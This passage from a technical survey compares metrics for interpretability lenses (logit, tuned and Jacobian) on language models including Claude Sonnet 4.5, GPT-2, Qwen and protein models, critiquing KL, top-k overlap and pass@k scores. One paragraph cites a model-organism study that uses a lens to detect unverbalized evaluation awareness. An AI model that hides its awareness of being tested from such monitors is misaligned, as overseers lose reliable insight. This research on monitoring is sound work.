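The tea–soup lens passes every yes-or-no test and has the best surprisal, but its forward KL is the worst by far because it gives "coffee" a probability of only 0.01. Precision@2 and top-2 inclusion give opposite results for the coffee–soup and soup–tea lenses. Someone who reads the lens's top few tokens hoping to find the model's answer among them needs top-k inclusion. Precision@k better suits someone who reads only the lens's first token and accepts any answer the model ranks highly.

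Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduced top-p presence in *LLM Microscope*, where they tried to predict from a model's layers whether its answer to a factual question was correct. They decoded each layer and gave a classifier the lens's entropy, the rank of the token the model generated, the negative log of the lens's probability for that token, and top-p presence for p = 0.5, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Top-p presence contributed very little, while the final layer's entropy and log-probability contributed most. This is only weak evidence against top-p presence, because the importance measure is known to favour features with many distinct values over yes-or-no ones, and the token's rank and probability carry much of the same information.

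In their results, the classifier did slightly better with the logit lens than with the tuned lens in all six comparisons, which covered three Llama models and two question sets. The logit lens and tuned lens scores were 0.847 and 0.846 in the closest comparison and 0.798 and 0.770 in the widest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tuned lens's closer match to the output evidently gave no advantage, perhaps because the classifier could learn its own corrections for each layer.

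### What the top tokens leave out

A token's probability affects top-k overlap only by determining whether the token is in the top k. The coffee–tea lens scores 100%, and so would a lens that gave "coffee" 0.98 and "tea" 0.01, as long as the other three tokens each stayed below 0.01.

Top-k overlap also ignores errors outside the set. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) gives a sense of how large these can be. It keeps a model's K highest logits exact and replaces the rest with a simple curve based on their ranks. With K = 100, the mean KL between the exact and reconstructed distributions was 0.068 for GPT-2 XL and between 0.060 and 0.085 across four models. With K = 500, it was between 0.019 and 0.030. A lens that made only these errors would almost certainly have a perfect top-5 overlap, although its KL at K = 100 would be higher than the swapped lens's 0.036. Because the curve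 was fitted to the real logits, a lens with a badly wrong tail could have a much higher KL.

Third, top-k overlap ignores the gap in probability between the last token in the set and the first one outside it. If the model's fifth and sixth tokens have probabilities of 0.0201 and 0.0200, a lens that swaps them loses a fifth of its top-5 overlap. It would lose the same amount if the probabilities were 0.10 and 0.001.

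The problem is worst where the model is nearly certain. Suppose it gives its top token a probability of 0.999 and each of the next four about 0.0002. One lens also gives the top token 0.999, but gives each of those four only 0.00000001, ranking them below other tokens. A second lens gives the top token 0.001 and spreads almost all the remaining probability over five tokens, including those four.

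| | First lens | Second lens |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 overlap | 20% | 80% |
| Forward KL | about 0.008 | about 6.9 |
| Model's probability on the shared tokens | 0.999 | 0.0008 |

The tokens ranked second to fifth hold less than a thousandth of the probability but make up four fifths of the overlap score. The last row suggests a simple fix, adding up the model's probabilities for the shared tokens instead of counting the tokens.

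Top-p sets avoid a fixed k, since they shrink when a lens's distribution is concentrated and grow when it is spread out. This makes the score depend on the scale of the logits, which does not affect the other four measures. It also favors lenses with spread-out distributions. A lens that gives every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability carries no information about the output, but its top-p set at p = 0.9 includes 90% of the vocabulary and so contains the output token about 90% of the time.

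### Chance levels and vocabulary size

If a lens picked its k tokens at random from a vocabulary of V tokens, each of the model's top k tokens would have a k/V chance of being among them, so the expected overlap is k/V. Precision@k and top-k inclusion have the same chance level.

| Vocabulary | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 amino acids | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-2, 50,257 tokens | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.02% |

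In a vocabulary of 20 tokens, two random sets of five share at least one token 81% of the time. When k exceeds half the vocabulary, the sets must overlap, and at k = 15 even the worst possible lens scores 67%.

Scores from different vocabularies therefore can't be compared directly. An overlap of 40% at k = 5 is 4,000 times chance for GPT-2 but only 1.6 times chance for amino acids. One can rescale the score so that chance becomes zero:

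(overlap − k/V) / (1 − k/V)

This gives 0.40 for GPT-2 and 0.20 for the protein model. The two numbers still aren't fully comparable, because large vocabularies contain near-duplicates. A model's top five tokens might include "tea" with and without a capital letter or a leading space, and a lens that lists different variants has a lower overlap even if the word is right.

Random guessing is also too weak a baseline, because some tokens are much more common than others. If "the" is among the model's top ten tokens at 30% of positions, a lens that always returns "the" has a precision@10 of 30%. *Future Lens* (2023) uses a stricter comparison. It decodes upcoming tokens from a single hidden state of GPT-J and compares the accuracy with that of a bigram baseline, which predicts from one preceding token alone. For tokens beyond the next one, the best method reached more than double the baseline's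 accuracy at the middle layers. GPT-J has a vocabulary of 50,400, so random guessing would be right 0.002% of the time, and almost any method would far exceed it. A bigram baseline would also make the early-layer scores of Yom Din and colleagues easier to judge, since even an early layer contains information about the current token.

### KL and top-5 overlap across layers

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) use both an overlap score and KL. They applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems and found that KL to the final output began to fall and top-5 overlap began to rise at about the same point, near the middle of the model. They take this as evidence that the second half of the layers mostly refines a prediction.

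Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned both curves into single numbers for 12 Qwen models on three datasets. One number is the layer at which KL falls below half of its highest value, and the other is the layer at which top-5 overlap first exceeds 0.3, or 1.5 shared tokens on average. Some of the results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, are:

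| Model | Layers | KL below half its maximum | Top-5 overlap above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28 | 1 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 28 | 22 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 25 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 41 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 58 | 60 |

In the 36 combinations of model and dataset, the change was never earlier by the overlap threshold than by KL, and the two layers were at most five apart in 35 of them. The exception is the first row, where the change is at layer 1 by KL and layer 23 by overlap.

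A likely cause is that the KL threshold is set at half the highest value. If KL were 30 nats at the first layer and 14 at the next twenty, it would fall below the threshold at the second layer, even though 14 nats is still worse than a uniform guess. The logit lens on GPT-2 had a similar spike at the input. A fixed threshold, such as one nat, would avoid this problem. Hu and colleagues describe both of their logit lens measures as somewhat unstable.

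### Protein models

*From Words to Amino Acids* applies the method of Csordás and colleagues to 26 protein models from seven families. These models predict which amino acid belongs at a position in a protein. The paper measures overlap with k = 1, because there are only about 20 amino acids, and also measures KL(final || layer). For proteins given as sequences, it uses a tuned lens trained on 435,458 proteins and computes the scores on 40 others.

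In every family, KL fell and top-1 agreement rose towards the last layers, but often at different times. Agreement was often already fairly high in early layers and stayed stable through much of the model, while KL changed little at first and then clearly declined. According to the paper, the top prediction is often fixed well before the end, and later layers mainly adjust the confidence. KL can fall a lot without any change in the top token, as it did when the flat lens's logits were tripled.

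Two other explanations are possible. The average agreement can stay constant while the positions that agree change. A lens that matches the model at 60% of positions at both layer 10 and layer 20 may match at different positions each time, so showing that predictions are fixed requires tracking individual positions. Common amino acids could also account for some of the early agreement. Leucine, the most common, makes up about a tenth of a typical protein, and a model may well rank it first more often than that when its prediction is uncertain. If it did so at 30% of positions, a lens that always returned leucine would have 30% agreement, six times the chance level. A tuned lens can learn to return leucine everywhere using only its constant vector. Reporting the agreement of such a constant lens would show how much of the early score depends on the protein.

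Some of the models also accept a protein's three-dimensional structure, encoded as tokens. The paper uses the logit lens for those inputs instead. When ESM3 was given both sequence and structure, KL stayed high through the middle layers and dropped sharply near the end, while agreement rose most in the final layers. This could reflect how the model handles structure, or only that the logit lens decodes the format of middle layers poorly. Running both lenses on both kinds of input would distinguish these explanations. When given only structure, ESM3 predicts structure tokens rather than amino acids, so the chance level is different again.

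A further test in the paper uses probabilities that top-1 agreement ignores. ProteinGym, a collection of 217 experiments, records how mutations affect proteins. For most of the models, the predicted effect at a given layer is

log q(new amino acid) − log q(original amino acid)

Neither amino acid has to be the top token, so a lens could have perfect top-1 agreement and still predict mutation effects badly. In the larger ESM2 models, these predictions correlated well with the experiments by the middle layers and improved little afterwards, although KL to the final output kept falling. The comparison isn't exact, because the mutation scores use the model's own output head and the KL curves use the tuned lens. Still, it suggests that the late fall in KL matters little for predicting mutation effects.

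## Three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5: opposite orders under different scores

In the larger protein models, KL to the output kept falling after the middle layers had become about as useful as they would get for predicting mutation effects. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 the conflict is sharper, because two scores put the same lenses in opposite orders. An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses in four ways:

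| Test | Model | Best lens | Behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the next-token distribution | Sonnet 4.5 | Tuned | Logit, then Jacobian, at most layers |
| Recovery of a known intermediate concept | Sonnet 4.5 | Jacobian | Logit, then tuned |
| Effect of removing a concept's direction | Sonnet 4.5 | Jacobian | Logit and tuned |
| Effect of swapping two concepts | Three Claude models | Jacobian | Logit and tuned |

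Sonnet 4.5 is the paper's default model. The appendix mentions several models only for the swaps. These are presumably Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, on which Gurnee and colleagues repeat their main results. They number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.

### Agreement with the output

For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues report KL to the model's next-token distribution, top-1 accuracy and entropy. The tuned lens predicts the output best at every depth, as expected, since it is trained to do so. The Jacobian lens is the worst of the three. Through most of the network, its KL is higher than the logit lens's, which makes no correction.

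Entropy doesn't compare a lens with anything, so it only supplements the other metrics in this group. In the five-token example, a lens that swapped the probabilities of "tea" and "soup" would have the same entropy as the model, 1.167 nats, but a forward KL of 1.917. Entropy is useful alongside cross-entropy because the difference between them shows whether a lens's logits are too large or too small.

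Two features of the Jacobian lens would raise its KL even if it decoded the state well. One is that it averages over later positions. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* writes the lens's response to a direction in the hidden state as the product of three factors: how strongly the direction affects the final state, how consistent the effect is across positions, and how consistent it is across contexts. Suppose a direction raises a logit by 1 at the current position, lowers it by 1 at the next, and keeps alternating. Its average effect over four positions is zero, so the lens discards it, even though it matters for the next token. The paper gives word type as an example of information that changes this quickly and document topic as an example that doesn't, and predicting the next token requires both.

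The other feature is a missing constant. Yan and colleagues write out the affine map that best predicts the final state from an intermediate one. It has a matrix W and a constant vector

b = average final state − W × average intermediate state

Unlike the Jacobian lens, which has a matrix but no bias vector b, the tuned lens has a bias vector, and at early layers this vector explains the tuned lens's whole lead over the logit lens.

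### A better KL from a term that ignores the input

Up to about layer 33, the tuned lens has a much lower KL to the output than the logit lens. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the tuned lens's learned constant, the KL between the two readouts fell to nearly zero. The tuned lens's matrix therefore has almost no effect at these layers, and the lens's advantage comes from the constant, a vector that is the same for every prompt.

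A constant can lower KL this much because some tokens are common everywhere. The best distribution that takes no account of the context is p̄, the average of the model's predictions, and its average forward KL is

average KL(p || p̄) = H(p̄) − average H(p)

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its predictions have an average entropy of 2 nats, and their average, p̄, has an entropy of 7 nats. A lens that gives every token the same probability has an average KL of 10.8 − 2 = 8.8 nats. A lens that always returns p̄ has an average KL of 7 − 2 = 5 nats. The second lens scores 3.8 nats better, although neither lens uses any information about the prompt.

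Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input at these layers. Its readout still includes the state, though, and only its improvement over the logit lens is independent of the input. On this model, the tuned lens's lower KL is therefore not evidence that it decodes early layers better. One remedy is to report the KL of p̄ as a baseline. Another is to give all three lenses a fitted constant before comparing them, which would also show how much of the Jacobian lens's high KL comes from lacking one.

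### The area under the pass@k curve

The second score, pass@k, uses a different reference, the known intermediate concepts in Gurnee and colleagues' six prompt sets. The sets cover associations, multi-hop facts, translation, order of operations, poetry and typing errors. Each concept is a single-token word, and the researchers look for it at one chosen position in the prompt. Pass@k is the share of concepts that appear in the lens's top k tokens at any layer.

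To avoid picking one k, they plot pass@k against log k, take the area under the curve, and scale it so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. It helps to see what one concept contributes. If k runs from 1 to K, a concept whose best rank at any layer is r counts as recovered from k = r onward, so its share of the area is

1 − log r / log K

and zero if r is above K. The area is the average of this quantity over the concepts. With K = 1,000, two invented lenses might give:

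| Concept | Lens A, best rank | Contribution | Lens B, best rank | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.67 |
| spider | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.67 |
| nine | above 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 0.33 |
| large | above 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 0.33 |
| Area | | 0.50 | | 0.50 |

Lenses A and B have equal areas but aren't equally useful. Lens A ranks half the concepts at the very top and never shows the other half. A person reading Lens B's top five tokens would find none of the concepts, but a program searching its top hundred would find them all. Because the scale is logarithmic, falling from rank 1 to rank 10 reduces the area as much as falling from 100 to 1,000. Reporting pass@1 and pass@10 beside the area would distinguish the two lenses.

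On Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens has the largest area on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens is small on multi-hop facts and associations and large on the other four. The tuned lens comes last, and it recovers almost nothing on associations and poetry.

Those two sets differ from the rest in the position where the lens is applied, which is a full stop in the association prompts and a newline in the poetry prompts. After a full stop, the likely next tokens are a line break or a common opening word such as "The", whatever the passage was about. A perfect next-token predictor would rank these first and might rank the concept thousands of places lower. In a multi-hop prompt, the position comes just before the answer, where related words are at least plausible. If "Mars" ranked 40th in the model's output, behind "red", a lens that copied the output at every layer would still score 0.47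 on that prompt without decoding any intermediate step.

The model's own output would therefore make a good baseline for this score, and the tuned lens's score may already be close to that baseline. All three lenses converge on the output in the last few layers, and a concept counts if it appears at any layer, so no lens can score much below the output if those layers are included. In that case, the tuned lens's near-zero scores on associations and poetry suggest that the Jacobian lens's results on those sets depend little on words the model was about to say.

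### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

The prompt about Mars and "red" shows the failure most clearly. The Jacobian lens's top token is first "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it returns fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens's top token is "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. When the prompt is the sequence of a fluorescent protein, the tuned lens shows the next letter of the sequence. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the tuned lens's training target, since the lens learns which early signals go with which outputs and then shows the output.

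A one-number example shows how a sensitivity can avoid this. Suppose a number x in the middle state is 1 if the model is representing "Mars" and −1 otherwise, each half the time, and a later layer adds 1 to the logit of "red" whenever x is above zero. A linear map fitted to the final state associates x with "red", with a slope of 0.5. But a tiny change to x from either 1 or −1 doesn't move it across zero, so the sensitivity is zero. The Jacobian lens therefore leaves out the later layer's contribution and shows only what x already represents.

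The result depends on how x is distributed. If x followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, some states would lie close to zero, where a small change has a large effect. The average sensitivity and the fitted slope would then both be 0.40, and both lenses would show "red". Yan and colleagues prove that the two are equal for any normally distributed states, and on this basis interpret the Jacobian lens as approximately the best linear readout. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* disputes the premise of normality, saying that hidden states in language models have heavy tails, with a few numbers far larger than the rest. If so, the heavy tails help explain why an average Jacobian and a fitted map behave so differently. They are probably not the whole explanation, because the tuned lens also differs by fitting KL instead of squared distance and by using only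 the current position.

### Removing and swapping concepts

A lens could list "Mars" because the word correlates with something in the state, even if the model makes no use of it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore intervened. Each lens assigns every token a direction in the hidden state. They removed the part of the state that lies along the concept's direction and measured the KL between the model's outputs before and after. On the multi-hop prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output roughly twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's. (Their text describes the removal as taking place at the readout position, and the figure's caption at all positions.)

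KL is used differently here. It measures the size of a change in the output, so higher is better, but it doesn't identify which tokens changed. The test also favors the Jacobian lens, because its directions are built from the model's sensitivities. Removing a direction that later layers amplify will disturb the output regardless of what the direction means.

The swap test is harder to pass by accident. The researchers swapped the state's components along two concepts' directions and counted how often the model's top token became the answer that the new concept implies. When "spider" becomes "ant", for example, the answer to a question about legs has to become 6. Swaps with the Jacobian lens succeeded substantially more often than swaps with the other two lenses at all three model sizes. Still, removing the logit and tuned lenses' directions had about half the effect of removing the Jacobian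 lens's, so the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* seems to go too far when it describes those two lenses as largely useless for interventions.

Swaps made with the Jacobian lens often fail. In another experiment in the paper, one swap, such as France for China, should change the answers to questions about capitals, languages and continents. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, reports that the expected answer appeared in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled the swap's strength.

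Swaps can also be less specific than they look. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation on four open models, includes a control question about Germany. Swapping France for China on Qwen2.5-7B left the control intact, with "Beijing" given a probability of about 0.005 as the capital of Germany. The same swap on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B gave it a probability of 0.72. A success count without this control would record the Gemma swap as a success.

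### Comparing the lenses with each other

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the three lenses pairwise on held-out text. Neither lens in a pair is the reference, so they used symmetric KL, which combines the KL divergences computed in each direction. (Adding the two values gives 0.478 for the flat lens and the model in the five-token example, and some papers halve the sum.) They also measured top-1 agreement and the cosine similarity between the two lenses' directions for the same token, averaged over the vocabulary. A cosine of 1 means the two directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles.

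| Layers | Cosine similarity | Symmetric KL | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Logit–tuned about 0.9; Jacobian near 0 with both | High for every pair | Near 0 for every pair |
| 38–58 | Jacobian–logit rises from near 0 to about 0.7 | Jacobian–logit still near its peak | Low |
| 62–92 | Not the main difference here | Jacobian–logit falls steadily; tuned stays far from both | Jacobian–logit is the first pair to rise |
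| Last few | Near 1 | Near 0 | Near 1 |

In the first row, the logit and tuned lenses look almost identical by cosine similarity, but their readouts are entirely different by KL and top-1 agreement. Both results are correct because the cosine compares only the lenses' matrices, while the difference between the lenses is in the tuned lens's constant term.

The Jacobian and logit lenses in the second row have no fitted constants, yet their agreement is low despite a cosine of 0.7. The large vocabulary makes this less surprising. If two lenses' logits for 50,000 tokens followed normal distributions with a correlation of 0.7, the lenses would share a top token only about one time in twenty, because so many other tokens could rank first. Real logits are not independent draws, but similar directions still don't guarantee similar top tokens. These are also the layers where Gurnee and colleagues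 most often find concepts with the Jacobian lens that they don't find with the logit lens.

### Is poor agreement a defect?

Gurnee and colleagues call the Jacobian lens's poor agreement with the output "a feature rather than a defect". They did not optimize the lens to predict the output, and in their tests the directions that best predict the output differ from those that best reveal intermediate steps and from those with the largest causal effect.

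Suppose the model is about to answer "red" and gives "Mars" a probability of 0.001. A lens that gives "Mars" 0.60 has at most 0.40 left for everything else, so its forward KL is at least 0.91 nats and its top-1 agreement at this position is zero. If "Mars" really is the leading concept at the layer being decoded, a lens that reports it must score badly against the output.

But the conflict is smaller if the concept only has to be near the top of the lens's ranking. A lens that gives "Mars" a probability of 0.09 and divides the remaining probability in the model's proportions can have a forward KL of only 0.09 nats. It would rank "red" first and probably "Mars" second, and second place earns 0.90 on the area score with K = 1,000. Good recovery therefore doesn't require a high KL, and the argument can't explain gaps of every size. Most positions in ordinary text may not have a separate intermediate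 concept.

Noise also produces a high KL. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens's readouts are mostly uninterpretable, and its disagreement with the output there isn't a strength. The defensible claim is that KL to the output doesn't measure what this lens is for. Comparing the lens's KL at positions where it finds a known concept with its KL at positions where it doesn't could support a stronger claim.

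Evidence from open models suggests that the two goals often go together. Yan and colleagues built variants of the Jacobian lens on Qwen3-8B and tested them on the same six kinds of task. One score counts the consecutive layers, going back from the last, at which the lens's top token is the actual next token. The other counts the layer-position pairs at which the intermediate concept is in the lens's top ten.

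| Jacobians included in the average | Next-token layers | Concept count |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of positions | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Strongest 20% of pairs | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Strongest 1% of pairs | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| All except same position | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Leaving out the same-position Jacobians should have produced a purer concept lens, but it lowered both scores. The researchers conclude that the two abilities are coupled. However, using only the same-position Jacobians slightly improved the next-token score and worsened the concept score, which is consistent with a trade-off. Apart from the last row of the table, the next-token scores differ by at most 0.06 of a layer. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that a lens recovers concepts better simply because it predicts the output worse.

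*JLence* reports higher top-1 agreement for the Jacobian lens than for the logit lens through the middle of the larger models. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens agreed with the output at 10.7% of positions and the logit lens at 2.7%. In layers 19 to 26 of Gemma-2-9B, the Jacobian lens agreed at 11–14% of positions and the logit lens at 6–8%, though the logit lens overtook the Jacobian lens near the end of the model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched or beat the Jacobian lens in the middle layers. These results differ from those for Sonnet 4.5, but the models are much smaller, and *JLence* computes Jacobians to the final layer, whereas Anthropic's default stops one layer earlier. *JLence* also doesn't measure KL, which could still favour the logit lens.

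### What the concept score leaves out

Every prompt in the six sets has a known concept, and the score measures only whether the lens finds it. If a lens lists "Mars" tenth after nine irrelevant words, those nine affect the score only by lowering the rank of "Mars". The score therefore doesn't estimate how often a word near the top of the list is a false alarm. Someone auditing a model doesn't know the concept in advance, so they have to decide which of the listed words mean something.

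The any-layer rule makes false alarms more likely. With 25 layers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a lens that ranked the vocabulary at random at each layer would place a given word in its top 1,000 at some layer about 40% of the time, and in its top ten about 0.5% of the time. The tuned lens repeats the same output across layers, so it has fewer chances for a false alarm than a lens whose list changes from layer to layer.

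*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows how much a score can depend on knowing which words to look for. Researchers used a Jacobian lens to predict whether a model would emit a particular marker, so each case had a definite right answer. The score is the area under a different curve, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Benchmark | Anthropic's readout | Extended word lists |
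|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Both columns used the same lens and differed only in which words the researchers looked for and how they combined them, yet the median went from barely above chance to moderately good. The six prompt sets avoid this choice by fixing one correct word for each concept, so their scores probably overstate how well the lens would work on a question whose answer nobody knows.

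*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, accepts that both the logit and Jacobian lenses find intermediate variables and that the Jacobian lens is better. Its author reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B but asks for more data on false positives. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies the lens to Olmo-3-7B and treats its readouts as descriptions, not as next-token distributions or as evidence that the model uses the information.

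### Repeating the comparison on open models

Gurnee and colleagues designed both the tests and the lens that did best on them. They restricted the concepts to single-token words, which suits any lens that reads out tokens, but they also looked for words the model might say later, which suits their lens in particular. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the comparison on Sonnet 4.5 because its weights are not public, but the code and prompts are, so others can run the same tests on other models.

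The closest replication is *The Jacobian lens*, a web tutorial that uses Qwen3.5-0.8B. It computes the Jacobians on 100 Wikipedia passages and scores both lenses with the same kind of area, taking the best rank over 23 layers.

| Prompt set | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Multi-hop facts | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Translation | 0.484 | 0.265 |
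| Associations | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The Jacobian lens scores best on all six sets, as it did on Sonnet 4.5. Its lead is large on four of them, but the other two provide little evidence. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and k up to 1,000, randomly ordered readouts would score about 0.013, so both lenses' poetry scores are close to chance. A model this small may not plan its rhymes, in which case there is no concept to recover.

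The best-rank rule also makes the Jacobian lens's lead look more uniform than it is. The Jacobian lens ranked the concept higher than the logit lens did in 59.5% of cases at layer 17, where its advantage was greatest, but in 15.8% of cases in the early layers.

Other comparisons are smaller. *J-Space* tries both lenses on Gemma-3-4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranks "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while "spider" appears in the logit lens's top eight only after layer 26. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looks for tokens that Minerva-7B represents but suppresses. Between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens finds them on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. The target token's rank differs between the lenses in only 14 of 125 cases.

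*JLence* uses a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. On Gemma-2-9B, the Jacobian lens ranks "Paris" first at layer 25, and the logit lens does so at layer 31. The gap is much wider on Qwen2.5-7B, where the Jacobian lens ranks "Paris" between 11 and 61 at layers 8 to 10, while the logit lens ranks it beyond 50,000 in the middle layers. Because "Paris" is the model's final answer, this test rewards early agreement with the output, the behaviour for which Gurnee and colleagues criticize the tuned lens. The intermediate concept is "France", which appears just behind "Paris" at the same layers on Gemma-2-9B.

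These experiments make it likely that the Jacobian lens recovers concepts better than the logit lens on models other than Claude, although an attempt on GPT-2 had the opposite result. They compare the Jacobian lens only with the logit lens, so the most striking part of the Sonnet 4.5 result, the reversal between the tuned and Jacobian lenses, still rests on Anthropic's own measurements. Poor training of the tuned lens is an unlikely explanation, since it had the best KL at every layer. The reversal would be fairly easy to check on another model. *J-Space* notes that Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability tools, has published Jacobian lenses for dozens of open models. Researchers could train a tuned lens for one of the smaller models and score it on the same six sets, with and without its constant.

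## The Jacobian lens on GPT-2: rank scores and common tokens

Most of the tests on open models favoured the Jacobian lens over the logit lens, but one on GPT-2 in 2026 favoured the logit lens. A self-described beginner ran it and posted it on the forum LessWrong. The test compared the two lenses on GPT-2 small (12 layers, 124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (24 layers, 355 million), at every layer except the last.

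### The result

The main score is the median rank, over 60 held-out prompts, of the model's final top token in the lens's ordering. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. Its median rank was in the thousands at early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43 throughout.

On GPT-2 medium, the post reports that the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at only the earliest of 23 layers, with a median rank of 221 against the logit lens's 220. Lower ranks are better, so the logit lens won that layer too, unless the post swapped the two numbers. Either way, a difference of one place in a vocabulary of 50,257 is too small to count as a win.

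The experimenter computed the Jacobians on only 30 text sequences, compared with Anthropic's 1,000. With 150, the Jacobian lens still lost at all 11 layers, and its median ranks at the first nine were 11,184, 12,717, 9,493, 3,596, 4,351, 1,756, 2,035, 457 and 405. A shortage of data is probably not the cause. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Jacobian lens beat both other lenses at recovering concepts on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with as few as 10 prompts. A coding error is possible but not obvious, since replacing the Jacobian with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed sensitivities matched the effects of small changes to the network to within one part in a million.

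The choice of positions mattered much more than the amount of data. When the experimenter excluded the first 16 positions of each sequence from the average, the Jacobian lens's typical median rank at early layers improved from 8,320 to 1,937, and excluding 32 brought it to 408. Gurnee and colleagues tried something similar on Sonnet 4.5 and saw no meaningful improvement. On GPT-2, a few opening positions evidently distort the average Jacobian. Even with the first 32 positions excluded, though, the lens still lost at every layer.

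A research engineer who tested GPT-2 medium separately also found the Jacobian lens behind the logit lens on next-token agreement. The engineer's explanation is that the Jacobian amplifies a few directions about ten times too much, and the proposed remedy is to add a multiple of the identity matrix:

q = softmax(W_U norm((J_ℓ + λI) h_ℓ))

Agreement improved at every layer as λ grew, but a larger λ also brings the formula closer to the logit lens. For large λ, the vector in brackets is almost exactly λh_ℓ, and the normalization removes the factor λ. Only a score above the logit lens's would therefore show that the Jacobian adds something. The engineer reports such a score at layer 12 (0.294 versus 0.275), though some of the samples had only 32 items.

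### What the test can show

The rank of the final top token measures next-token agreement, and Gurnee and colleagues also report that their lens does worst on next-token agreement. The main result therefore doesn't contradict their paper.

The experimenter's other measure comes closer to the lens's stated purpose, which is to find what the model might say "now or in the future". It uses the log-probability that each lens gives to the tokens one to five places ahead. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens was 8 to 9 nats behind at every distance. On GPT-2 medium, the gaps were:

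| Places ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens behind by (nats) | 4.97 | 6.75 | 7.24 | 7.18 | 7.28 |

This gap hardly changes after the third place, and it is smaller than on GPT-2 small at all five distances. If anything, the lens did a little better on the larger model, though two models are too few to establish a trend. The post, however, describes the gap as widening steadily with distance and takes it as a sign that a larger model doesn't help.

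A gap of 8 to 9 nats means that the Jacobian lens must have done worse than a uniform guess on GPT-2 small. A uniform guess loses 10.8 nats per token, so for the Jacobian lens to do no worse than that, the logit lens would have to lose less than 3 nats. That would be a good score for the whole model on the next token, and it is not plausible for a token five places ahead. Doing worse than uniform takes confident errors, and shrinking the logits towards zero would remove a good part of the gap. A log-probability score at the best logit scale for each lens would show how much of the gap comes from how the lenses rank tokens.

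The tokens that actually follow are still only a rough proxy for what the lens is meant to find. *Silent Alarm* describes the readout as content that the model could verbalize. Most of the next five tokens in any text are ordinary connecting words, and an intermediate concept such as "Mars" may never appear among them. The GPT-2 test also has no prompts with known concepts, and the Jacobian lens clearly won elsewhere only on tests with such prompts.

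### Four ways to summarize ranks

The median is only one way to turn many ranks into a number. Suppose three lenses give the model's top token these ranks at five positions:

- Lens A: 2, 2, 2, 20,000 and 40,000
- Lens B: 50 at every position
- Lens C: 1, 1, 100, 100 and 100

| Summary | Lens A | Lens B | Lens C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank | 12,001 | 50 | 60 |
| Median rank | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Geometric mean rank | 91 | 50 | 16 |
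| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.41 |

As with KL, the mean depends almost entirely on the worst positions, and they don't affect the median. The geometric mean comes from averaging the logarithms of the ranks, as the area under the pass@k curve does up to its cutoff, so a change in rank from 1 to 2 raises it as much as a change from 1,000 to 2,000. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank, and a higher average is better. A change in rank from 1 to 2 lowers the reciprocal rank by 0.5, while a change from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers it by only 0.0005, so this summary suits someone who reads just the first few words.

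*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) plots the mean rank of the possible answers to multiple-choice questions at each layer under the tuned lens. The early ranks are so large that the plots need an enlarged inset to show which answer leads at later layers. A logarithmic axis would show both the early ranks and the later differences at once.

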